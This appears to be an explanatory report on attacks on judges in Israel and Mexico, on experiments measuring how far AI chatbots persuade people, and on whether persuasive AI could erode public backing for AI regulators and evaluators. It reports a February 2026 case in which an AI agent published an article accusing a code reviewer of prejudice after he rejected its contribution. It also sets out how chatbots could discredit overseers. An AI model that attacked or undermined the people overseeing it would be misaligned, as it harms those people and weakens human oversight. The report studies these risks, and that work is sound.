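In January 2023, Benjamin Netanyahu's new government in Israel announced sweeping changes to reduce the judiciary's power. Ministers argued that unelected judges were making decisions that belonged to elected politicians. In July, parliament passed a law that stopped courts from overturning government decisions as unreasonable. The Supreme Court struck the law down in January 2024.

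A 2023 poll by the Israel Democracy Institute, a research organisation, found that most voters for the governing coalition supported the overhaul and most opposition voters opposed it, although most Israelis preferred a compromise, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Democracy Institute* page.

Trust in the Supreme Court had begun to decline earlier. Around the start of 2021, The Jerusalem Post ran an article on why it was falling. More recently, trust has been fairly steady. In 2024, 39% of Jewish Israelis and 35.5% of Arab citizens trusted the Court, and in 2025, 41% of both groups did. In July 2026, another pollster found that 42% of Israelis trusted it, according to the Institute for Liberty and Responsibility's *Public Trust in the Judicial System* (2026).

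The rise among Arab citizens may be due to chance. The survey described in Israel Democracy Institute's *IDI Publishes Its Annual Israeli Democracy Index 2025* (2025) included only 364 Arab citizens, too few to measure a change of 5 or 6 points reliably. The survey does show that they trusted the Supreme Court more than any other institution, and that only 17.5% trusted the government.

Trust in almost every Israeli institution was below its long-term average in 2025, and 46.5% of respondents agreed that it would be best to dismantle all the country's political institutions and start again. Israelis trusted the Court more than the politicians who wanted to weaken it. The Institute for Liberty and Responsibility's *Public Trust in Government Institutions* (2026) reports that only 18% of Israelis trusted the government and 12% trusted parliament in July 2026.

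Trust in the Court had not collapsed overall after three years of conflict with the government. But the stable average could hide losses among coalition voters and gains among their opponents, as in Argentina. The war that began in October 2023 also makes the trend harder to interpret, because it changed Israelis' opinions of the government, the army and the country's prospects at the same time.

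### Mexico's elected judges

Mexico was among the countries that redesigned their courts in the late 1980s and 1990s so that they might defend against authoritarian rule, according to *How Latin America's Judges are Defending Democracy* (2025). Andrés Manuel López Obrador, president from 2018 to 2024, often called judges corrupt. When the Supreme Court blocked some of his popular policies, including military control of the National Guard, he attacked its decisions. O'Donohue thinks that the policies were almost certainly illegal, and that the dispute was a case of court-baiting that won the president a mandate to weaken the courts.

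López Obrador's party won the 2024 elections by a wide margin, and in September, his last month in office, Mexico amended its constitution so that voters would elect judges. Court employees went on strike and law students marched, but they could not stop the amendment.

The election victory is weak evidence that the attacks changed anyone's opinion of judges. López Obrador was popular for many other reasons, and people who voted for his party's social policies got its plans for the courts as well. Some Mexicans may also have distrusted judges long before he became president. To show that he persuaded people, researchers would need surveys of his supporters and opponents from before and after the disputes over the National Guard, like the Argentine data but covering years instead of weeks.

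Electing judges can also appeal to people who don't want weaker courts. They might expect elected judges to be harder to bribe, or like having a say. But only about 13% of Mexico's electorate voted in the first judicial elections in June 2025, so support for the idea probably wasn't very strong, although some opponents boycotted the vote.

### Protest and public opinion as protection

Drawing on these countries, O'Donohue argues that public opinion rarely stops a government from overpowering the courts, and that "societal mobilization", meaning coordinated action by organisations, officials, businesses and citizens, protects them much better. Striking or marching for months shows more commitment than telling a pollster that judges should be independent, which takes no effort.

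Israel is O'Donohue's best example. Trade unions and technology executives joined large protests that lasted for months. Leading law firms and law professors condemned the overhaul, economists warned of the cost, and military reservists threatened not to serve. In O'Donohue's account, this pressure did not persuade Netanyahu, but it pushed his defence minister to call publicly for the plan's suspension and gave the Supreme Court more legitimacy when it struck down the July law. Only about four in ten people in Israel trust the Court, so a determined minority can apparently do more for judges than average trust in the Court would suggest.

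His other example, Brazil, is less convincing. President Jair Bolsonaro threatened to impeach judges, defy a ruling and close the highest court, and a coalition of parties then defeated him at the polls. The parties had to organise, but they won because more people voted against Bolsonaro than for him, so the result depended on public opinion. Voters may also have opposed him for many reasons besides his attacks on the courts.

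Protest has failed elsewhere, including in Poland in 2017 and Mexico in 2024. A fair test of O'Donohue's claim would include all protests of this kind, successful or not, and compare them with similar disputes in which few people protested.

The Israeli protesters had unusual advantages. Netanyahu's coalition held 64 of 120 seats, so a few defectors could deprive it of a majority, and the country depended on the reservists and technology companies that were protesting. Orbán had two-thirds of the seats and could have lost several members without losing an ordinary vote. The outbreak of war also interrupted the overhaul, so the protests were not the only reason it stopped. The dispute over who chooses judges has continued, and the Israel Democracy Institute's *Supreme Court* page includes a warning that the selection process has become politicised.

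Mobilisation depends partly on public opinion. People who march for a court presumably come from the minority with strong diffuse support for it, so attacks that weaken this support leave fewer people willing to march. Public opinion also affects whether politicians fear the protesters. A minister is more likely to break with his government if he thinks many of its voters agree with them.

O'Donohue's 2026 article gives mobilisation a more limited role than before, arguing that courts can protect democracy when allies mobilise for them and no single group controls the selection of judges. This fits the difference between Israel and Hungary. In January 2024, the Israeli Supreme Court was still independent enough to use the support it had received. In Hungary, Fidesz had taken control of nominations in its first months in power, and by the autumn of 2014 protesters would have been defending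 a Constitutional Court where the government had chosen most of the judges.

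## How far AI systems can change political opinions

The campaigns against judges in Poland, Hungary and Israel needed people to write and repeat the accusations, whereas an AI chatbot can argue with thousands of people at once. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text how to reply to almost anything a user types. Since 2024, researchers have run several very large experiments on how much talking with a chatbot changes people's political opinions. These experiments covered policies and candidates, so their results apply to courts only indirectly.

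### Conversations with voters before three elections

In December 2025, *Nature* published a study by Lin and colleagues of voters in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American part had 2,306 participants, who knew that a chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). They rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the chatbot, which was randomly assigned to argue for one of the two. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes a conversation of only three rounds of messages, in which the chatbot had instructions to be respectful and factual.

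People who already supported the chatbot's candidate hardly moved. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after talking to the pro-Harris chatbot. Published accounts differ on how far the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, gives 1.51 points, while Gabriela Czarnek, one of the researchers, gives 2.3 in Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*. According to both accounts, the effects were up to about four times as large as those of political advertisements in 2016 and 2020.

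The 3.9-point shift is a change in the average rating, not the percentage of voters who changed sides. The American conversations seldom changed how people planned to vote, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Lisa Argyle, a political scientist who was not involved in the study, told the magazine that people felt warmer towards the opposing candidate but didn't change their view of their own candidate.

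The effects were much larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, opponents of the chatbot's candidate moved about 10 points towards him. Familiarity with the candidates may explain the difference. Americans had argued about Trump for nine years, whereas Mark Carney in Canada and Karol Nawrocki in Poland had never held elected office before 2025. If so, chatbots should also change opinions of a little-known judge more easily than opinions of a famous court.

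### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), the largest study so far, compared 19 language models to find out why some persuade better than others. It recruited 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, who each talked to one of the models about one of 707 political issues. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, raised agreement with the position it argued for by 11.8 points out of 100.

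The table shows how much various changes to a chatbot added to its effect.

| Change | Added effect (points) | Effect without it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to give many facts and much evidence, instead of only to be persuasive | +2.3 | 8.3 |
| Training for persuasion, open models | +2.3 | 7.3 |
| Training for persuasion, leading commercial models | +0.6 | 9.8 |
| Ten times as much computing power in the model's basic training (predicted) | +1.6 | 10.6 |
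| Tailoring arguments to the individual | +0.4 | 8.5 |

The training for persuasion used a second model, which had learned from 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which replies change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the second model selected the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, roughly the level of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign with little money could therefore build its own persuasive chatbot and avoid any restrictions large AI companies place on theirs.

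Ordinary updates can affect persuasiveness even more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the two were about the same size.

Tailoring messages to each person added less than half a point on average, even when the model had the person's age, gender, party and written reasons for their opinion. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages did not clearly persuade Americans better than a generic one. These results give little support to the common fear that AI systems would persuade by working out each person's weak points. Argyle, Busby and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction either. In the much larger British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, however, a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 moved people by 6.9 points, and a conversation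 with the same model moved them 3.6 points more than the message did.

Chatbots that made more factual claims were more persuasive. Each additional checkable claim was associated with 0.3 more points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between versions of the chatbots. Instructions to give evidence worked better than instructions to tell stories or appeal to people's moral values, and instructions to make moral appeals worked less well than simply telling the model to be persuasive.

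That link is a correlation, but the election experiments tested it directly. When Lin and colleagues stopped the chatbot from citing facts, its effect fell by more than half in Canada and by 78% in Poland. The chatbots also rarely used anger or social pressure, according to Czarnek. So their method was very different from a president's one-line insult of a judge.

### More claims, more errors

Chatbots that make more claims also make more false ones. In the British study, 81% of the chatbots' claims were accurate, according to an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when it was told to pack its arguments with information and 78% when it was given other instructions.

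Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective methods would shift people's opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among those who disagreed with it at first. It would make about 22 claims per conversation, of which six or seven (30%) would be inaccurate. The average version made fewer than six, of which about one (16%) was inaccurate.

The false claims seem to result from the number of claims the models make. David Rand, who worked on this study and the one in *Nature*, suggests that a model that has to keep producing facts eventually runs out of good ones. To check whether lies persuade better, the researchers told one model to invent information, and it was no more persuasive than before. This was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

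In all three countries that Lin and colleagues studied, chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents, even though both had instructions to stick to facts.

### Chatbots against champion debaters

Any persuader might move opinions by several points in a ten-minute conversation, so the effect of AI is easier to judge when compared with that of skilled people. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared the two in four experiments with 6,923 people between October 2025 and May 2026. In the first three, participants exchanged typed messages about one of ten British policy proposals with either a person or one of several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or an AI. A control group chatted with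 an AI about a non-political topic.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. Four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues, spent an average of eight paid hours researching them and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
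|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI's lead over the coached debaters comes from their experiment alone, while the other rows show averages across experiments. Coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. They improved by 1.0 point, which could be due to chance.

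The AI wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, it made around 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its advantage therefore came from the amount of information it could deliver, which fits the earlier results.

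The contest suited the AI because the human persuaders couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for an answer, as a real campaigner could. Canvassers also normally work face to face rather than by text. The persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to, and a friend or a trusted party leader might do better with far fewer words.

Participants were poor at detecting false claims. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had lied (a correlation of 0.05). People also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

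The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and the canvassers raised them by 7 pence. Donating part of a small, unexpected bonus is very different from changing one's vote or joining a protest.

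### What remains months later

Much of the effect wears off. After a month, about a third remained in the American election experiment, and between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained in the British study of 2025. The 2026 experiments have the longest follow-up, a survey in September 2026 of 2,782 people who had talked about policies five to ten months earlier. The AI's effect on them had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

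The 1.9-point effect is statistically significant, but the true figure could be from 0.4 to 3.3 points. The researchers registered the main experiments in advance, but not the follow-up. Still, participants' desire to please the researchers would not easily explain an effect that lasts most of a year.

How much a lasting effect of 2 points would change public opinion depends mostly on how many people have such conversations. If 1% of a country's adults had one and reacted as the participants did, average opinion would shift by 0.13 points at first, and 0.02 points of that shift would remain some months later. Repeated conversations might sustain or increase the effect, but these experiments did not test that.

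It is hard to get people to discuss politics with a chatbot in the first place. The participants in the British studies had signed up for paid surveys, and many of those in the 2026 experiments took part more than once. They could leave after two exchanges but typically stayed much longer, so the topic did not bore them. Someone at home has no such incentive to spend 14 minutes discussing rail policy with a stranger's chatbot. A chatbot that people already use for other things would not need to attract them. The psychologist Jacob Teeny told Science News that such a chatbot might slip politics into an answer about dinner.

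### Telling people that a message comes from AI

In both 2025 studies, the AI persuaded participants even though they knew they were talking to an AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, tested the effect of that knowledge with 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Everyone read a message by GPT-4o in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group saw a label saying that an expert AI model had written the message, another saw a label saying that a human policy expert had, and a third saw no label.

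Support for the policies rose by 9.7 points on average. It rose 1.0 point less with the AI label than with the human label, a difference that could be due to chance, and almost exactly as much with the AI label as with no label. The sample was large enough that the AI label is unlikely to have reduced the increase by much more than 3 points. Older people were an exception. Their support rose about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human label.

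Other research is more mixed. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 review, describes several experiments in which people were more sceptical of messages with an AI label. In one, people were more willing to act on legal advice from an AI than from a lawyer, but only when they didn't know which was which. The results may differ partly because researchers measure different things. Readers can rate a source as less competent and still be persuaded by its arguments.

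The wording of the label probably matters too. "Expert AI model" is a flattering description, and a label that named the party or government behind a chatbot might put off more readers. Gallegos and colleagues also chose policies on which few people have firm opinions, so that the messages could change people's minds.

In experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones and Wong, 2026), participants trusted AI advisers more than human ones, by 83% to 65%. A consistently unhelpful model still persuaded participants 48% of the time when they got no feedback on whether its advice was right, and people rarely get such feedback in politics.

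Teaching people how AI systems work may help them resist persuasion more than a label does. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes an exercise in which people play the part of a language model in training. The exercise made them less susceptible to persuasive AI in several realistic situations. Neither people's knowledge of AI nor their trust in it accounted for the change, so the researchers can't yet say why it happened.

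### When both sides have chatbots

In the three main studies, participants heard only one side of a question in each conversation. Real voters also hear from opponents, journalists and friends, as Vargiu and Nai point out, and they can ignore a source they dislike. If two equally good chatbots argued opposite sides to the same person, their effects might largely cancel out. The person might also end up better informed, or just more confused, because people were poor at recognising false claims.

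Equal access to chatbots would not guarantee equal influence. People may choose a chatbot that agrees with them, and in the American experiment, conversations with chatbots that agreed with the user changed little. One party could also pay for millions of conversations while the other paid for a few thousand. Hackenburg and colleagues add that even if everyone used the same models, companies could favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

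### From policies to courts

A limited search found no experiment in which an AI system tried to change people's trust in a court, a regulator or a similar institution. Effect sizes from related experiments suggest that one would be worth running. In Nelson and Gibson's experiment, law professors' charge that judges are "politicians in robes" lowered diffuse support by about 7 points more, on a 100-point scale, than their legal complaint did. That difference is close to the effect of GPT-4.5's short written messages on opinions about policy. The comparison is rough, because the baselines differ and the questions measure different attitudes.

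Diffuse support could be harder to move than opinions about policy. The ten proposals that Hackenburg and colleagues first used in their 2025 study started with moderate support, so opinions had room to move either way. But many Americans have firm party loyalties that shape what they think of the Supreme Court. Twenty claims about bad rulings might lower only specific support.

A chatbot that attacked a court could cite unpopular rulings, which most high courts have made, as well as ethics stories and long delays, so many of its claims could be true. It could present them calmly and, like an organised smear, without naming a politician as their source. It is harder to support a charge that judges are dishonest with checkable facts than a charge that they are slow, and a model told to give evidence of dishonesty might well invent some.

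Chatbots could also defend courts. Justices' speeches failed to persuade people who disapproved of a decision, whereas AI systems changed opinions most among people who initially disagreed with them. In the 2026 experiments, 48% of participants who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders. The result may not carry over to a court under attack, because opponents' views can shift further and presidents rarely denounce policy proposals.

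An experiment could settle much of this by randomly assigning people to a chatbot that attacks a court, one that defends it, both in turn, or one that discusses something else. Researchers would need to measure diffuse support before the conversations, immediately afterwards and several months later.

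## Whether persuasive AI could weaken public backing for the people who oversee it

Legislators, regulators, outside evaluators, company boards and individual reviewers can have authority to restrict, correct or stop an AI system. Their decisions may cost a company money or take away something its users like, so they can expect attacks, as judges can. A chatbot that changes people's opinions of a policy by several points might also change their opinions of these overseers.

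### Who needs the public's backing

Legislators and regulators depend on public support directly. Voters can remove a legislator, and a regulator needs elected politicians to fund it and preserve its powers. In the United States, the heads of independent agencies are also less protected than federal judges, because presidents can now remove them.

Outside evaluators, who test AI models for dangerous abilities, depend on whoever gives them access, which may be a government that requires tests or a company that permits them. Reviewers inside a company depend on their employer. Public opinion protects both groups only if it affects what the government or the company does. In autumn 2026, Trump announced that six leading AI developers had agreed to voluntary safety principles, including work with "independent auditors". The agreement states no consequences for a company that doesn't comply, according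 to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. If a company dropped its auditor, the auditor would have to hope that customers, employees or politicians objected.

### Support for rules and trust in regulators

Americans strongly support rules for AI. In September 2026, 86% favoured requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% opposed this, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten think it is extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. In Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 66% wanted more regulation, up 6 points since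 December 2025, and 12% wanted less.

Americans have much less confidence in the government and companies that might apply the rules. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a February survey of 5,119 adults, found that 67% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. About six in ten lacked confidence in companies to develop it responsibly. In the Quinnipiac survey, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

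Americans also disagree about who should oversee AI. Navigator Research let people pick up to three bodies they would most trust to regulate it. Independent experts got 48%, a new federal agency 33%, and AI companies and an international organisation 21% each, while 17% trusted none of them. When voters had to choose one overseer in December 2025, they split between the tech industry (28%), state governments (26%) and Congress (24%), with only 11% choosing the president, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

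None of these questions measures diffuse support, and the United States has no dedicated federal AI regulator to ask about.

People can have little confidence in regulators and still support regulation. In the Reuters poll, 57% of voters thought the Trump administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress. Someone who lacks confidence in the government because they expect it to be too weak might still defend a regulator that was strict.

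### A president, a political fund and an AI agent

Politicians can attack overseers of AI much as they attack judges. On 14 September 2026, Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to AP's *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026). Two days earlier, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had called for slower development and for outside evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had agreed with his concerns. Trump's post was his third rejection of AI safety rules in three days, according to Scribner's *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs* (2026). In the same post, he accused Amodei of pretending to be a "perfect little angel" (Townhall, *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk*, 2026).

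Trump was attacking people who wanted more oversight, not an existing regulator. He denied their honesty by calling them a conspiracy, so the post would count as an attack if its targets were judges. But he also claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. He accepted that the government may restrain AI but denied that anyone besides the president was needed to do it.

House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Trump ally, replied that rushed regulation would make the US lose the race with China. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science and technology advisers, told Altman and Amodei to slow down if they thought it necessary, but to stop pretending that their motive was "purely altruistic". He pointed out that their companies could be liable for a damaging cyberattack, according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026).

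Polls taken soon after the president's posts do not show the public quickly moving towards his view. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports on a poll that ended on 20 September, in which 73% thought it more important to develop AI safely than to stay ahead of other countries, and 23% thought the opposite. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes a survey from 16 to 18 September in which views did not closely follow partisanship. Neither poll interviewed the same people before and after the posts, so both could have missed a modest effect. Republicans were also hearing a different message from Steve Bannon, a hard-right ally of Trump who was calling for federal action.

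AI companies and their investors can attack overseers through political funds. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, sponsored the RAISE Act, which requires major AI developers to report on their safeguards against catastrophic risks. When he ran for Congress in 2026, a fund called Leading the Future campaigned against him. Its donors include Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and the investor Marc Andreessen. By June, the fund had spent $7.6 million against Bores through a subsidiary, according to AP's *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (2026). Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports that the total later passed $8 million and that Bores lost.

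On policy, Leading the Future says it supports regulating AI but wants Congress to take the lead. It also attacks Bores's honesty, calling him "bought and paid for" and pointing to money from Anthropic and its investors. Groups partly funded by Anthropic had spent more than $10 million to support him. His known industry supporters therefore spent at least as much as his opponents, so his defeat is poor evidence that the attacks worked.

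In *Alex Bores*, his own account of the campaign, Bores claims that the fund's founders wanted to "make an example" of him and that Democratic leaders had already told candidates in competitive races to avoid the subject of AI. As a candidate, he had an interest in portraying his opponents as bullies. But spending on this scale could deter other legislators without changing voters' opinions of AI regulation, much as threats can frighten judges without changing public opinion of courts.

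The clearest case of an attack by an AI system is much smaller. In February 2026, an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks online with little supervision, published an article attacking Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who reviews contributions to a free program for drawing charts. Shambaugh had rejected the agent's code because the project requires a human to be involved in new contributions. The article accused him of prejudice, as the software developer Simon Willison noted on 12 February (Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*). Critics of judges usually make a similar charge, that the judges are not impartial.

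The agent's operator later came forward anonymously and denied ordering the article or reading it before it appeared. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, his series of posts on the episode, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The agent's settings included instructions to have strong opinions and not back down, but none to attack anyone. Even if the agent acted on its own, those settings may have made the attack more likely.

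Shambaugh's impression was that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, usually where people had linked directly to its article instead of his reply. He reports that a news site then attributed quotations to him that an AI system had invented, so some readers saw a distorted version of his defence. The dispute had nothing to do with public support for AI regulation, but it is relevant because the agent targeted a person with authority over its work.

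### Credibility and party loyalty

Attacks on courts work mainly on people who trust the attacker, and few politicians or executives are trusted on AI. In the poll that the Los Angeles Times reported, 67% of Americans disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, and trust in the leaders of AI companies is even rarer. A company that openly attacked its regulator would probably persuade few people, so it has good reason to work through a fund with a neutral name. People trust independent experts most to regulate AI. If the 2017 experiment with law professors is a guide, a respected AI researcher who called an evaluator dishonest could do more damage than a president who did the same.

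Party loyalty shapes opinions of courts too, but voters in both parties support AI regulation. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) found only small differences between the parties in May over whether rules should mainly protect the public. The parties disagree more about the danger. In October, after Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", Democrats were considerably more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of human extinction from AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

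| Opinion (2026) | Democrats | Republicans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protecting the public should come before innovation | 83% | 77% | Fox News |
| There should be more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | Navigator Research |
| Government regulation should be stricter | 80% | 61% | Reuters |
| AI is developing too fast | About 75% | About 50% | Los Angeles Times |
| There is a high risk of human extinction | 40% | 24% | The Pulse of NH |

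Confidence in the government as a regulator has followed party lines much more closely. The next table, from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), shows the share of each party that had little or no confidence in it. Joe Biden, a Democrat, was president in 2024, and Trump was president in 2026.

| Little or no confidence in | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
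|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |

Republicans seem to have changed their minds quickly. In March 2025, two months after Trump took office and before he had had much time to regulate anything, 54% of them had at least some trust in the United States to regulate AI, according to Mahoning Matters. Among Democrats, 56% had little or no trust then, close to the 2024 figure, so most of their loss of confidence came later and may be a reaction to what the administration did. The March 2025 question was worded differently, so this sequence is uncertain.

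The overall pattern resembles the one in Poland, where voters' ratings of the justice system reversed when the government changed. An AI regulator could therefore lose one party's trust at every change of president, even if no one attacked it. The party out of power could then attack a regulator that many of its listeners already distrusted.

### Unpopular decisions and penalties for the attacker

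Americans have lost very little to AI oversight so far. Pollsters ask them about safety in general, and they may approve of it as people approve of independent courts, until a judge cancels a policy they like. The Quinnipiac question mentioned a drawback, slower development, but few people would notice a delay to a model they have never used. A regulator that withdrew a popular chatbot would affect people personally. Gottfried and colleagues found that 24% of adults use chatbots daily and 20% have used them for medical advice.

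A company could exploit this with its own version of court-baiting. It could release a popular feature that probably breaks a safety rule, wait for the regulator to block it, and then tell users that officials had taken it away. This report documents no such case, and users may be less hostile to regulators than a company would hope. Navigator Research found that 62% of frequent AI users and 57% of people who love the technology want more regulation, though they might still object when a rule affects a product they rely on.

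Voters may do little to punish a politician who attacks an AI regulator, since Driscoll and Nelson found a smaller penalty for attacking an agency than for attacking the Supreme Court. AI is also a secondary issue for most voters. In Navigator Research's October survey, 21% named AI among the five issues the president and Congress should focus on, compared with 61% for inflation and the cost of living. But the share naming AI had tripled since December 2025, so the penalty could grow.

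Companies don't stand for election, but they can lose customers and employees if they attack the people who oversee them. Using a political fund makes these losses less likely because people may not connect the fund's advertisements with a product they use. An AI agent has no votes or customers to lose. Its operator has a reputation to lose, but the operator in the February case stayed anonymous and left the agent running for six days after the article appeared.

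### Whether people would hear AI as an expert or a partisan

Most people will discount a chatbot's attacks on a regulator if they treat the chatbot as they treated Trump in 2017, but the attacks could do much more damage if people treat it as they treated the law professors.

There is good reason to expect AI's effect to be closer to that of the professors. Persuasive chatbots argue calmly from facts, and in some experiments people trusted AI advisers more than human ones. Americans who use chatbots also tend to think that they learn from them. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 28% of all adults said that using chatbots made them better informed and 5% said it made them less informed. Only 49% of adults use chatbots, so more than half of users said that chatbots helped.

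On the other hand, if the company behind a chatbot wants weaker rules, a chatbot that criticises an AI regulator is more like a defendant complaining about the judge than a neutral expert. Few people trust the leaders of AI companies, so many would probably discount the criticism if they recognised the company's interest. Chatbots could also acquire partisan reputations from their makers. Musk owns the company that makes Grok, and Trump has quarrelled publicly with the head of the company that makes Claude. A Democrat and a Republican might react differently to the same argument from one of these chatbots.

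People's reactions would therefore depend on whether they noticed that the message served someone's interests. In a private conversation about another subject, they may not notice. Telling them they are talking to an AI doesn't help much, but a label such as "this company opposes the regulator it is describing" might. Researchers could test this by showing everyone the same criticism and telling only half of them who benefits from it.

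As with judges, accusing overseers of bias would probably do more harm than listing their delays and mistakes. Some overseers are more exposed to this accusation than judges are. For example, an evaluator who needs a company's permission to test its models has an obvious reason to stay on good terms with that company. A chatbot could describe this conflict of interest accurately and still leave people with the false impression that the evaluator had hidden something.

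### New institutions

A new AI regulator would start without the goodwill and familiar symbols that protect an old court. Chatbots seem to change people's opinions of unfamiliar candidates more than their opinions of famous ones, so an unfamiliar regulator might also be easy to discredit. Many Poles had no clear opinion of their country's Constitutional Tribunal in 2015, when the government began attacking it. The example is only partial because the government also took control of the tribunal.

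But a new regulator has no unpopular decisions for an attacker to cite, and people who have never heard of it may not care what anyone says about it. Such indifference may also explain why criticism of an obscure Czech ruling had no significant effect. A new regulator might also benefit from resembling the independent experts whom Americans say they trust most, at least if presidents of both parties didn't interfere with its staff.

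The larger disadvantage of a new institution is that its political opponents can block it without passing a law. Opponents of the Supreme Court usually have to pass one to weaken it, and the public can see them do it. An opponent of AI regulation in Washington only has to prevent Congress from creating a regulator or funding it. Most voters can favour a regulator and still not get one if few of them care enough to insist. Attacks that only made supporters less enthusiastic could therefore succeed, even if a majority still told pollsters they wanted more regulation.

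### A rough estimate of the effect

A simple calculation gives a sense of how much a persuasive chatbot could change public opinion. It multiplies the effect of one conversation by the share of the effect that remains later and by the share of the public that has the conversation. If a conversation lowers support for a regulator by 10 points on a 100-point scale, 40% of the effect remains after a month, and 10% of adults take part, the result is:

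10 × 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.4 points

This is an illustration, not a forecast. The first two numbers are close to the results of experiments on people's views of policies, but support for an institution may be harder to change. The third number, equivalent to roughly 27 million American adults, is a guess. The table shows how other assumptions change the answer.

| Assumption | Calculation | Fall in average support |
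|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 × 0.40 × 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Only 15% of the effect remains, as after several months | 10 × 0.15 × 0.10 | 0.15 |
| People have one such conversation every month | 6.7 × 0.10 | 0.67 |
| The chatbot reaches everyone who gets news from chatbots (13%) | 10 × 0.40 × 0.13 | 0.52 |
| The chatbot reaches all daily users (24%) | 10 × 0.40 × 0.24 | 0.96 |
| The chatbot reaches all users (49%) | 10 × 0.40 × 0.49 | 1.96 |
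| An equally persuasive opposing chatbot reaches half of the same people | 10 × 0.40 × 0.05 | 0.20 |

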